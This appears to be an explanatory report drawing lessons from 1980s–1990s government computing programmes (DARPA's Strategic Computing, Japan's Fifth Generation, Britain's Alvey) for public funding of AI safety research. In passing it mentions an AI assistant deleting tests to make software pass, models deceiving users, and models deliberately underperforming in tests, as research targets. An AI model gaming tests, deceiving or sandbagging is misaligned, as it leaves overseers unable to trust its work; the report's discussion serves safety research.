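# Lessons from past government computing programmes for publicly funded AI safety research

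## What the past programmes were and what public AI safety research is

Governments have paid for computing research since the 1940s, when the US Army funded ENIAC, the country's first electronic digital computer. The National Research Council's history of US federal support, *Funding a Revolution* (1999), traces time-sharing, the Internet and much of computer graphics to public money. In the 1980s several governments became more ambitious and set up large programmes, each with a named goal and a budget. The United States wanted intelligent machines and a stronger chip industry, Japan wanted a new kind of computer, and Britain wanted its firms and universities to do research together. Since about 2023 governments have also been paying for AI safety research, and the officials who design that spending face many of the same decisions.

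*AI safety research* here means research meant to prevent harm from AI systems. It includes testing (for example, whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent if someone words the request cleverly), security (for example, whether a thief could copy the model) and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It also includes *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. For example, an AI assistant asked to make a piece of software pass its tests might delete the tests, which meets the request as worded but is not what the programmer wanted. Alignment researchers study how to train systems that don't do this.

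A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe, defines frontier systems by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so a company that stops improving its models can drop out of the group. *Compute* is the processing capacity that developers and researchers use to train, run and study models. They often measure it in GPU-hours. A hundred graphics chips (GPUs) running for a day provide 2,400 GPU-hours.

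### Six earlier programmes

In the table below, DARPA is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military. The NSF is the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of university computer science.

| Programme | Dates | Public cost | Stated goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion on top of DARPA's other computing research | Machine intelligence | Missed the goal, with some technical successes along the way |
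| SEMATECH (US) | Founded 1987, federal money until 1996 | About $100 million a year | Stronger US chip manufacturing | The industry recovered; economists dispute how much SEMATECH contributed |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992, plus a short follow-on | About ¥54 billion | Parallel computers that reason by logic | Working prototypes that found no market |
| Alvey Programme (Britain) | 1983–1988 | About £200 million | Joint research in information technology by firms and universities | Lasting research links, little commercial gain |
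| MOSIS (US) | From 1981 | Running costs, paid by DARPA and later the NSF | Quick, cheap chip fabrication for university researchers | A working service that outlasted DARPA's interest in it |
| Exascale Computing Project (US) | 2016–2024 | About $1.8 billion, without the machines | Software for computers that do a billion billion calculations a second | The first US machine passed that speed in 2022 |

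The costs are hard to compare, even before adjusting for inflation. Roland and Shiman's figure for Strategic Computing, in *Strategic Computing* (2002), counts only the extra money. For SEMATECH, the National Research Council counts seven years at $100 million each, while *Collaborative R&D*, a review of joint research schemes in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the end of federal support to nine years after the founding. The outcomes are more contentious than the costs. Roland and Shiman found that even DARPA veterans of Strategic Computing disagreed about its goals and achievements.

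Programmes also differ in whether they start from research results or from an application. *Technology push* means choosing applications based on research results, as when a chemist at 3M accidentally made a weak glue and the company later used it in sticky notes. *Demand pull* means choosing the application first and directing research to serve it, as when a hospital asks for a thermometer that gives a reading in one second and engineers build one. Most large programmes combine the two, and their managers often argue about the proportions.

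### Four forms of public funding

Public money for research usually takes one of four forms, which differ mainly in who sets the agenda and who owns the results.

In a **directed programme** an agency picks a goal and pays contractors to reach it. DARPA is the usual model. Its programme managers, many of them on short tours from university or company laboratories, set broad guidelines, drew proposals from researchers they knew and gave large contracts to a few universities such as MIT and Stanford. The agency sets the agenda, although DARPA's managers took many of their ideas from the researchers. The contractors usually own what they invent. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, US universities can patent and license the results of federally funded work, and the government keeps a right to use them. A current example of a directed programme is Safeguarded AI, run by Britain's Advanced Research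 and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams that include specialists in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification.

A **cost-shared consortium** is a group of firms or institutes, often rivals, that jointly pay for, direct and share research. They do *precompetitive research*, whose results rivals are willing to share because those results don't decide who wins customers. Competing bakeries, for example, might jointly pay a laboratory to find out why flour spoils, but they would never pool their recipes. Governments often join by offering *matching funds*, public money in proportion to what the private members contribute. SEMATECH brought together twelve of the largest US chip makers in this way. Members normally share the results among themselves and try to keep them from outsiders, which is awkward when taxpayers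 have paid part of the cost. Economists had expected consortia to support long-range work, but most looked only three to five years ahead, as Issues in Science and Technology also noted.

With a **shared facility**, the government pays for equipment that no single user could afford, and users bring their own research questions. The operator's influence comes from deciding who gets access and for how long. Users generally own their results, sometimes on condition that they publish them. MOSIS was a shared facility for making chips, and public supercomputers are shared facilities for computing.

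A **grant fund** leaves most of the agenda to researchers. The funder publishes a scope, applicants propose projects and expert reviewers choose among them. The NSF has worked this way for decades, making fairly small awards to individuals at many universities. Recipients or their universities usually own the results, and the funder expects them to publish. The scope still limits what researchers can propose. For example, the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for alignment research, accepts projects on two challenges set out in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them.

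In practice, programmes mix these forms or change from one to another. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, began as a directed DARPA programme and later became part of a network that the NSF ran for researchers generally. Having several funders also helped. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research both turned down Michael Stonebraker's proposal for a relational database, which stores information in linked tables, because the Defense Department was already supporting other database work. The NSF and two other military offices funded it, and relational databases later became a dominant type.

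### Why governments pay for research that firms underfund

The economic argument starts from *spillover*, the benefit that one organisation's research brings to others who did not pay for it. Similarly, a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door, but the beekeeper earns nothing from the apples. The National Research Council explains that ideas spill over easily because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much for everyone else, and because keeping others from using it costs money. A firm pays the whole cost of its research but collects only part of the benefit, so it invests too little.

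Companies do fund some basic research, even if too little. IBM and AT&T both ran large basic research laboratories. Both dominated their markets, so they could expect to capture more of the benefit. The National Research Council describes AT&T's research spending as in effect a tax on its telephone customers. When competition increased, both companies tied their research more closely to products.

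Some useful results have no buyer. Everyone gains from a common thread size for nuts and bolts, but no single manufacturer has much reason to pay to develop one and then give it away. Tests of AI systems may have the same problem, since a test is most useful when every developer uses it. Governments also fund research because they need the results themselves. The US Department of Energy needed supercomputers to design nuclear weapons, and the US government created DARPA after the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 to avoid another technological surprise.

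A large spillover is not enough to justify a grant, because the firm may do the work anyway. The grant must also have *additionality*, meaning that it produces research or results that would not have existed without public money. If a homeowner takes a grant for insulation that she was about to buy, the grant has no additionality, even if the insulation makes her house much warmer. The US government's Advanced Technology Program shared the cost of risky industrial research. A study for the programme, NIST's *Advanced Technology Program*, favoured projects that had a wide gap between the return to society and the return to the firm, and that firms would underfund or delay without help.

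Competition can also produce too much research. Firms may copy a rival's product with small changes to steal its customers, crowd into a field with one big prize, or spend heavily to finish a few months sooner. The National Research Council took this problem seriously but still presumed that markets generally underfund research, citing work by the economists Charles Jones and John Williams. It concluded that governments should look more closely at where the money goes. That seems right for AI, where developers racing to build more capable systems can spend enormous sums and still neglect some kinds of research.

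Safety research only partly fits the case for public funding. Many harms from AI fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of fake intimate images, where the developer bears none of the harm to victims. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a competitor that does not. Even harm to customers can get too little attention. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a provider that sells access to a language model to competing firms, and found that the provider may spend too little on safety because it does not receive the full value of the improvement. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so its result applies only to ordinary failures such as toxic output or bad advice.

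*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that developers have good commercial reasons to fix faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot that invents facts, but that preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers. Exploratory safety research also costs a lot upfront and produces ideas that rivals can use. Trout calls public grants essential for this work, but argues that compulsory insurance could pay for some of it. The evidence of underinvestment is limited to press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted more priority for safety research. None of this measures the size of the shortfall. Still, a proposal to spend public money on a fault that customers already complain about should explain why developers won't fix it themselves.

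### How long results took to reach use

Federal funding for computer science research in the United States grew from under $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995. According to the National Research Council, it supplied roughly 70% of university research money in computer science and electrical engineering from 1976 on. This funding helped build a *technology base*, the general stock of methods, components and trained people that can be used for different applications as needs arise.

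The products came decades after the research. DARPA was funding speech recognition in the early 1970s, and a successful continuous speech recognition product for personal computers arrived in 1997. Defence money supported methods for shading three-dimensional images in the 1960s, and these reached consumer products in the 1990s. The graphical interface of 1990s personal computers drew on work that DARPA had funded some 30 years earlier. The National Research Council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012) also described incubation periods of years and even decades.

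These delays were partly due to hardware. The mathematics behind speech recognition needed faster processors and more memory, and expensive graphics machines used the shading methods long before home computers did. Research reached industry faster through people than through products. American universities awarded 19 doctorates in computer science in 1966 and over 900 in 1995, and many industrial research managers told the National Research Council that educated students were the most valuable result of university research. These students were also a main route for *technology transfer*, the movement of results from the laboratory that produced them to the people who use them.

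This history supports only limited conclusions. The National Research Council admitted that its choice of cases shapes the lessons, and that history cannot show what would have happened without federal money. Some big advances, such as the personal computer, needed little federal money and came mostly from industry. In AI safety, the delay between research and use will probably vary. A wholly new way of building safe systems might take decades to reach use, as speech recognition did, but a better test can be run on existing models at once. The UK's AI Security Institute dates only from November 2023, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that safety non-profits around the world have already adopted its testing tools.

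### Present public schemes

The schemes below change quickly, so each row carries a date.

| Place | Scheme | Form | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government testing body | Took its present name in June 2025; formerly the US AI Safety Institute |
| US | National AI Research Resource pilot | Shared facility | Opened by the NSF in January 2024 |
| UK | AI Security Institute | Government research body | Over 100 technical staff by August 2026 |
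| UK | Alignment Project | Grant fund | Over £27 million for more than 60 projects; closed to applicants in August 2026 |
| EU | AI Factories | Shared facility | Began in 2024; supercomputers for researchers and start-ups |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Government research body | Began in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years |

Britain's schemes are the most relevant to alignment. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department, so it can hire researchers and test models itself as well as fund others' work. It has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its access depends on the companies' goodwill.

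The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million, a week after the White House called for similar funding, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. By February 2026 it had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also got compute. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

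Larger sums are going to security. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counted £621 million of itemised spending in a British plan of 24 October 2026, of which £415 million went to four security programmes. The cyber items include £70 million for a centre on software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a national "Cyber Shield". Comparisons of countries' spending on AI safety need to separate this kind of cyber defence from research on AI systems themselves.

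## Managing a ten-year programme: staff turnover, budget cuts and choice of suppliers at DARPA

DARPA has no laboratories, so its results depend on the programme managers who spend its money. Each manager runs one area, such as speech recognition, and competes with the others for a share of the budget. In the 1980s most of the computing managers worked in the Information Processing Techniques Office, which had its own director.

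In the 1960s and 1970s a DARPA manager with an idea could telephone a researcher, and if the two agreed, the written proposal was a formality. *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* (Gilliam, 2025) quotes Frank Heart, who led the ARPANET work at the company BBN, as saying that the network went from contract to running equipment in nine months. The informality also led researchers outside the favoured university departments to complain that DARPA overlooked them.

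Congress changed the contracting rules just as DARPA was starting Strategic Computing, its ten-year programme to build intelligent machines. Agencies now had to advertise contracts worth more than $10,000 and wait 30 days before negotiating, and the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 required open competition for most of them. The act also limited contact between officials and possible contractors, so managers could no longer freely plan research with the people who might do it. One manager, Paul Losleben, said he had twice his old budget and was accomplishing less. Another, Ronald Ohlander, whose budget grew from $14 million to $55 million, mostly wanted more staff.

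Open competition changed DARPA's choice of contractors less than one might expect. Roland and Shiman report that a call for new computer designs drew 92 responses but led to only one contract with a newcomer, the start-up Thinking Machines. The other five contracts that year went to projects DARPA already knew.

### Eight schemes in ten years

Strategic Computing was hard to manage because its parts depended on each other. A self-driving army vehicle needed software that could recognise a road, and that software needed faster computers. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to coordinate the work. By default, managers followed DARPA's tradition of taking big risks for big gains. This tradition encourages managers to back bold projects, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a vision project and a chip project will fit together.

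Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme and directed the computing office, kept the plan in his head. He thought research was unpredictable, so each step should depend on the results of the last. He gave his staff a grid of computer types and contract sizes: $50,000 to $100,000 for exploration, a few hundred thousand dollars for a rough model and over $1 million for a full machine. But he never explained how much of the budget should go to each size, and because the method depended on him, it ended when he left.

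Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had worked at NASA and wanted dated milestones leading to military products, because he thought Congress would pay for those. His plan depended on research being finished on time. For example, managers planned to run battle simulations on BBN's Butterfly computer, which DARPA would not evaluate until the spring of 1986, and they had no agreed procedure for handling a delay.

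Lynn Conway, an expert in chip design, joined DARPA to run the programme day to day. She wanted to coordinate all the offices involved but never got the clear authority she needed to do it. Kahn thought she worked for him, she thought she worked for Cooper, and Cooper left the question open for months. In 1984 Cooper took the programme out of Kahn's office and then created a separate office for applications, which put a new barrier between the people building military systems and the people developing the technology for them. Conway left in March 1985, Cooper in July and Kahn in September. None of them left a written method, and the programme had no formal head for over a year.

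Ohlander, who managed the AI projects, proposed making one contractor responsible for fitting everyone's work together. In computer vision this was Carnegie Mellon University, which was supposed to combine components from eleven other groups. The scheme needed contractors who would hand over parts that fitted, and a manager prepared to cut off those who didn't. Ohlander left in 1985 too. A successor considered making cooperation a condition of funding but decided against it, and Carnegie Mellon found that its own software worked better.

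Saul Amarel, a computer scientist from Rutgers University, took over the computing office after only two months of overlap with Kahn. In 1986 he merged it with the applications office, which put about three-quarters of Strategic Computing's money under one director. The merger needed a few years of steady funding to show results, but Amarel spent much of his two years defending the budget.

The mathematician Jack Schwartz, who took over in 1987, did not believe that anyone could plan such a complex technology. He said DARPA should behave like a surfer waiting for a good wave, not a swimmer struggling against the current towards a fixed point. He cut AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989 and favoured *parallel computers*, which split a problem among many processors and were improving quickly. This approach required DARPA to give up its stated goal of machine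 intelligence if other technologies offered better opportunities. Schwartz left in 1989, and the next director, Barry Boehm, restored the AI funding.

DARPA had six permanent directors between 1983 and 1993, and Roland and Shiman think the staff changes were enough by themselves to disrupt the programme. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of their book, argues instead that expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) and self-driving vehicles failed because the methods and computing power of the time were inadequate, whoever was in charge. This is convincing for expert systems, which still did not work at the size DARPA wanted after faster computers arrived. But turnover does harm even when the goal is out of reach. Researchers can't plan their work if one director cuts their funding and the next restores it, and a new director takes time to learn which projects are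 hopeless.

### Squires's funding rule

The eighth scheme belonged to Stephen Squires, who ran the programme's work on new computer designs and stayed until 1993. Roland and Shiman call it arguably the most successful. It worked as follows:

1. DARPA gave small sums to many ideas that existed only on paper.
2. If an idea looked sound, the team got more money for a simulation or a small prototype.
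3. If the prototype showed that the design could grow, DARPA paid for a full working machine. Universities usually needed an industrial partner at this point, and the team had to supply software as well as hardware.
4. DARPA bought some of the finished machines for other researchers.

Squires stopped projects that had not made enough progress, usually after two years. He also required contractors to let others in the programme use what they had developed, so a failed project could still be useful. For example, he ended Columbia University's Non-Von computer project, but Thinking Machines used the project's idea for storing data on many disks at once.

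The other half of the scheme was to change one component at a time. Squires called this "gray coding", after a way of ordering binary numbers so that each differs from the next in a single digit. He had studied ILLIAC IV, a parallel computer that DARPA funded in the 1960s and 1970s. Its designers used new processors, memory, storage and circuit boards all at once. When the chips fell a year behind schedule, the builders had to substitute smaller ones, which disrupted the rest of the design. The machine ran at about a twentieth of the planned speed. Squires concluded that a team should limit itself to one new technology if possible, so that it could trace any fault.

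In its first contract with Thinking Machines, DARPA paid $3 million for a prototype with about 16,000 very simple processors, with an option to pay $1.65 million more for a machine four times as large. The company finished the prototype in May 1985, six weeks early. DARPA officials tried it and exercised the option immediately.

To see how the rule spreads a budget, suppose an agency has £24 million over six years to find a way to detect when an AI model is deceiving its user.

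| Years | Projects | Money for each | Total | What a project must show to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 30 | £100,000 | £3 million | It detects planted deception in a small model |
| 3–4 | 10 | £600,000 | £6 million | It still works on a much larger model |
| 5–6 | 3 | £5 million | £15 million | End of programme |

The 20 projects that stop after two years cost £2 million together, a twelfth of the budget. The alternative is to choose three projects at the start and give each £8 million. If only three of the 30 ideas are any good and the agency can't tell which, its three choices will include none of the good ones about 72% of the time. A team that changes one component at a time would, in year 3, move its detector to a larger model but keep the same test questions. If the detector then fails, the size of the model is the likely reason.

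Using small trials to decide what to fund only works if they predict the results of large ones, and sometimes they don't. The review *ARPA and SCI* points out that neural networks, the basis of today's AI, were disappointing in the 1980s partly because computers were thousands of times too slow and datasets thousands of times too small. A manager applying a two-year limit would have stopped the research.

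Squires did not always follow his own rule either. He backed BBN's Monarch, a computer with custom processors, switches and circuit boards. It ran over budget, and BBN ended it in 1989. But Roland and Shiman report that DARPA had agreed to only one medium-sized prototype, with options for more, so it could withdraw after adding $385,000 to an initial estimate of $4.8 million.

### The budget cuts of 1986

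In December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. Half the first year's cuts fell on the Defense Department. Reagan exempted military pay and the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile defence programme, so everything else in the department lost more. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA's two computing offices absorbed 62% of the cuts to its technical offices. Their combined budget for 1986 fell from $244.5 million in January to $169.4 million in July, and their Strategic Computing funding fell from $123.5 million to $83.4 million.

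The AI managers spread the cuts across their projects, so Carnegie Mellon, for example, got one self-driving vehicle instead of five. Squires protected the prototype computers, which lost less than 4% of their funding. He cut the rest of his programme, which included general software, programming tools and ways of measuring performance, by 86%. He also obtained $15.2 million for 1987 from the missile defence office in exchange for advice on its computing.

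Some insiders say Strategic Computing would have achieved more without the cuts. The cuts certainly delayed the programme, and several military projects never got the parallel computers they were expecting. But expert systems still did not work at the size DARPA wanted after funding rose back to $132 million in 1988. The cuts probably harmed the parallel computers more. Squires's choice kept several promising machines alive but left programmers without enough tools to use them.

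### The dispute over Thinking Machines and Intel

By the early 1990s DARPA was spending heavily on *massively parallel* computers, which use hundreds or thousands of processors. *High Performance Computing*, a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, puts DARPA's share of an $800 million federal computing initiative at $275 million in 1993, the largest of any agency. Squires wanted a machine that could do a trillion calculations a second. In *Ultracomputers*, the computer designer Gordon Bell (1992) criticised DARPA's "military-like, tactical focus" on that speed and on massive parallelism.

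In the spring of 1993 other manufacturers complained that DARPA favoured Thinking Machines and Intel, which together had about two-thirds of the market. DARPA had paid both companies to develop their machines and then bought machines for researchers, including at least 24 of the roughly 150 that Thinking Machines sold by 1994. Congress asked for an investigation, and in May GAO reported that DARPA had made no major purchases from the two companies' main rivals. GAO called the placement of machines "unjustifiably biased toward two contractors", although it credited DARPA with getting early prototypes to researchers quickly. It also found that DARPA had emphasised hardware too much and that the software was still too primitive to make the machines useful.

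DARPA had a reason to place these machines with researchers, since a new type of computer improves when people use it and find its faults, and no one else was likely to buy the first few. But a manager who has backed a design for years wants it to succeed, and buying rival machines is one of the best ways to find out whether it deserves to. Squires decided both which designs to fund and which machines to buy. He lost his post in August 1993, and Roland and Shiman write that he had played favourites and responded poorly to other people's ideas.

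In 1990 Thinking Machines led the market, with sales of about $65 million and a profit, according to *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (1995). It lost $20 million in 1993 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. Roland and Shiman list many explanations, including extravagant management, competition from larger companies and the end of the Cold War. Commercial customers had bought only about a tenth of its machines, and many of those in research laboratories apparently sat idle because they were so hard to program. Some people also think that DARPA's support shielded the company from the market for too long. Intel, by contrast, had other products to sell and could absorb a disappointing one.

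### Why nobody reviewed the programme

Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993 without any public assessment. DARPA had stopped publishing annual reports on it after 1988 and never released a plan for a second phase. The computer projects had moved into the new federal computing initiative, which aimed for speed rather than machine intelligence. Congress did not ask what had happened to the original goal, since it had no obvious occasion to do so.

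DARPA commissioned a history of the programme, which Roland and Shiman began in 1992. The contract took eight months to settle because DARPA's agents wanted the right to reject the manuscript. A later office director, Howard Frank, decided that DARPA should not pay for the book, reasoning that people would call a favourable history a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one. The funding stopped, and the historians never got full access to the records. They found no overall account of the programme's cost until Roland filed a freedom of information request after the contract ended.

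They conclude that Congress should require a review whenever it funds research on this scale. Agencies exaggerate to win money and then obscure the results when projects fail, and by some estimates about 85% of DARPA's projects fail. Without a review, later officials and politicians learn nothing from these projects.

The argument against compulsory reviews is that they make managers timid. Barry Leiner, who ran DARPA's networking research, turned down Strategic Computing money partly because he thought such a large programme would attract scrutiny and opposition. Fear of public failure also seems to change research. Martin Marietta, which was building the self-driving vehicle, had to give public demonstrations and avoided new technology that might embarrass it. Alexander McKenzie, who worked on the ARPANET at BBN, said in an interview quoted by Gilliam that the government had lost a lot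 by moving from free rein towards accountability.

These objections are strongest against checks during the work. McKenzie wanted more accountability for results and less for small expenses, and a final review can hold managers accountable for results. Reviewers can also judge a set of projects together. If 20 of 30 cheap projects fail, the manager may have done well, but if none fails, the manager was probably too cautious. Some managers would still worry about their reputations, so reviewers should say in advance that they expect failures.

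Leaving reviews to the agency is not enough. DARPA commissioned histories of 21 of its projects from the Institute for Defense Analyses. *DARPA Technical Accomplishments Volume II* (Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman, 1991) explains that they covered projects with important outputs and adequate data. Such histories can show how successes happened, but not how often projects fail or what the failures had in common. Congress can also order reviews when it wants to. The House Armed Services Committee requested GAO's *High Performance Computing and Communications* (1994), which examined how well the successor programme set its goals and measured progress.

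### Rules for a public AI safety programme

Short appointments bring in people who know current research, which matters in AI. But a ten-year programme should not lose its leaders all at once, as DARPA did in 1985. Staggered terms of four or five years would avoid this. Each new manager should overlap with the old one for perhaps six months, three times the overlap Amarel had.

A manager should record, in a page or so, why a project got money, what result would justify more and what result would end it. The next manager will then know the policy, even if they decide to change it. The programme also needs a written list of what to cut first if its budget shrinks. Test sets and shared software are easy to cut because no single team owns them, but Squires's experience suggests protecting them.

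**Stopping and scaling.** A team studying interpretability might have to show that its method works on a second model, then on a much larger one, with the acceptable error rate fixed beforehand. Two years is probably too long to wait for the first check when developers release new models every few months. But some problems may appear only in the most capable models. For example, a method for catching models that deliberately underperform in tests is hard to try out on a model that can't do this. The programme could reserve perhaps a tenth of its money for work on such problems and exempt it from the small-scale trial.

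A public programme may fund a frontier developer's safety research while also accepting its donations and paying for access to its models. The official who funds the developer should not choose which models other researchers use. It would be better to give researchers credits they can spend with any supplier, and to ask them to test important results on models from at least two developers. The programme should publish what it buys, what access and compute it is given, and who supplies them. Where access depends on companies' goodwill, as it does for Britain's AI Security Institute, staff have a reason to avoid offending those companies even when neither side pays the other.

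**The final review.** The programme's founding documents should set aside money for an outside reviewer, guarantee access to records and give the reviewer the right to publish. Otherwise a later director can do what Frank did. The review should contain:

- the goals that officials gave when they asked for the money, with every later change and the reason for it
- the cost and result of every project, including the ones that managers stopped
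- cases where managers broke their own funding rules, and what happened
- purchases from each supplier, and the alternatives that managers considered
- what blocked each failed project, so that others can try again if the obstacle disappears

Some findings, such as a reliable way to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, would have to go in a confidential annex. The last item on the list may be the most useful in the long run. The self-driving vehicles that DARPA funded in the 1980s were useless to the army, but *ARPA and SCI* notes that they led directly to the DARPA races that produced today's driverless taxis.

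## Choosing between technical approaches: Japan's Fifth Generation project and Britain's Alvey Programme

Squires's method narrows a range of ideas, but someone must first decide how wide that range should be. Japan and Britain made opposite choices in the early 1980s. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) put about ¥54 billion into the Fifth Generation project, which relied on a single approach called logic programming. Britain's Alvey Programme and DARPA's Strategic Computing both began a year later, partly in response. Alvey divided £350 million of public and company money among four fields, one of which had four branches, including logic programming.

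### Why Japan chose logic programming

In *logic programming*, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them, rather than following steps the programmer has written, as in most programming languages. For example, a program might contain the facts that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chie's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If someone asks for Chie's grandparent, the computer applies the rule to the facts and finds Aiko. Each such step is a *logical inference*, and engineers measured speed in inferences per second. The best-known logic programming language is Prolog.

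A *parallel inference machine* is a computer built to make these inferences on many processors at once. The work is hard to divide evenly. If 100 processors compare a lawyer's new case with 1,000 old ones, one comparison may take a second and another an hour, so the machine has to keep moving work to idle processors.

Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, relays project researcher Koichi Furukawa's account of the planning. Between 1979 and 1981, a committee of roughly 100 people held more than 100 meetings. The committee also considered large databases, workstations, distributed computers and scientific supercomputers. Earlier national projects had helped Japanese firms catch up with foreign ones, and MITI now wanted original technology that other countries would use, even if it was riskier.

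Logic programming appealed to the planners because it seemed to connect two ambitions. People could use it to write down knowledge, and engineers could build parallel processors to run it. The planners set a target of 1,000 processors making between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second. According to Warren in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, the best Prolog systems of the time managed about 40,000 inferences a second.

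### ICOT's staff, money and machines

In 1982 MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to run the Fifth Generation project. The ministry paid the whole research budget, which came to about ¥8 billion for the first three years, ¥22 billion for the next four, ¥21 billion for 1989 to 1991 and ¥3.6 billion for an extra year. MITI had to negotiate each year's sum with the Ministry of Finance.

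In 1991 ICOT had 90 members, and another 500 people worked on the project at contractor companies (Uchida, 1994, *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*). Most of ICOT's researchers were on loan from computer manufacturers, normally for about three years. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the scientific director, and most of the other research leaders stayed throughout, so ICOT avoided the leadership turnover that damaged Strategic Computing. But Warren's understanding was that ICOT could not choose most of its own staff, and they went back to their companies just as they were becoming experienced.

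The speeds in this table come from Ueda (2018), in *言語をつくる* ("Making languages"), a talk by the researcher who designed the project's main language.

| Machine | Year | Processors | Inferences per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-I | 1983 | 1 | 35,000 |
| PSI-II | 1986 | 1 | 330,000 |
| Multi-PSI | 1988 | 64 | 5 million |
| PIM/m | 1992 | 256 | 200 million |

The last two rows are not quite comparable with the first two, because the parallel machines ran a different language, KL1, in which each inference takes slightly less computation. The project still met its speed target, but it met its target of 1,000 processors only if the processors in separate machines are added together. ICOT built five models of parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

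ICOT replaced Prolog because programmers could not use it to run several tasks at once and make them wait for each other's results. KL1 allowed this, but it lacked Prolog's automatic search. Prolog tries one possibility and goes back to try another if the first fails, while KL1 commits to a rule once it has chosen it. To find all of a person's grandparents, a KL1 programmer would have to write the search by hand. Warren thought this made KL1 too awkward for most users, and that the project had moved away from its original idea.

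ICOT's researchers also wrote PIMOS, an operating system in KL1, and MGTP, a program that proves mathematical theorems. MGTP's speed increased almost in proportion to the number of processors, and the program later settled some open problems in algebra. Another program, Helic-II, compared a criminal case with old judgments and the penal code and predicted possible verdicts.

*The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) found that the project's applications never got beyond demonstrations and that the computer manufacturers had become disenchanted. A high-level committee organised by MITI decided that companies could not commercialise the results within a few years.

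### Why ordinary computers overtook ICOT's

In Warren's judgement, commercial processors already matched ICOT's single-processor machines by 1992. In 1993 ICOT released KLIC, which translates KL1 programs into C so that they can run on standard computers. Uchida, giving the project's own figures, puts KLIC's speed at 2 million inferences a second on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on a DEC machine, compared with about 0.8 million for each processor in the PIM/m. The commercial processors therefore ran the project's language about 2.5 and 4.6 times as fast as a processor designed for it. KLIC may have been a better translator, and the tests may have differed, but the custom hardware had clearly lost its advantage within about a year.

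This happened mainly because ordinary processors had a much larger market, and manufacturers used the income from each generation to design the next. ICOT made about 100 copies of its first machine and 300 of its second, and each new design took years. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) accepted that general-purpose machines could improve faster than anyone could finish a specialised one, but expected specialised machines to win eventually. They have done so for neural networks, because the chips that run them have an enormous market, which logic programming never had.

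Warren blamed the plan, because he thought MITI had run ten years of basic research like an industrial development project, with the stages, milestones and machines fixed beforehand. ICOT did plan each stage in detail only after the previous one, and replacing Prolog was a large change, but the final product was always going to be a purpose-built computer. Building it meant developing new processors, a new language and a new operating system together, which Squires had learned from ILLIAC IV to avoid.

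The custom hardware also made ICOT's main programs hard for outsiders to use, because they ran only on ICOT's own machines. ICOT made its software free in 1992, and MITI then paid ¥1.3 billion a year for two years to move it to standard computers. By December 1994 more than 2,100 people had copied ICOT's files. If ICOT had used standard computers from the start, it could have had these users, and heard their complaints, years earlier.

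### The case that the project succeeded

In June 1992 foreign computer scientists came to a workshop in Tokyo to assess the project, and most praised it. Warren judged its research equal to that of the best comparable institutes in Europe and the United States. Many of these reviewers worked on logic programming. One of them, Shapiro (1992), compared the workshop to "a well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the MITI officials present, in which his colleagues stood up in turn to ask for more funding. He agreed with much of what they said, but thought ICOT had shown that its approach was practical without showing that it was better than the alternatives.

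The argument that the project trained people is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether logic programming was a good idea. *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) draws on more than a year of working at ICOT. ICOT gave engineers from rival companies a place to work together, put them in touch with universities and encouraged them to publish abroad, all of which was unusual in Japan at the time. It produced many PhDs and several professors. Uchida counts about 30 project researchers who moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993. The loan system that hurt ICOT's research also sent trained engineers back to every participating company.

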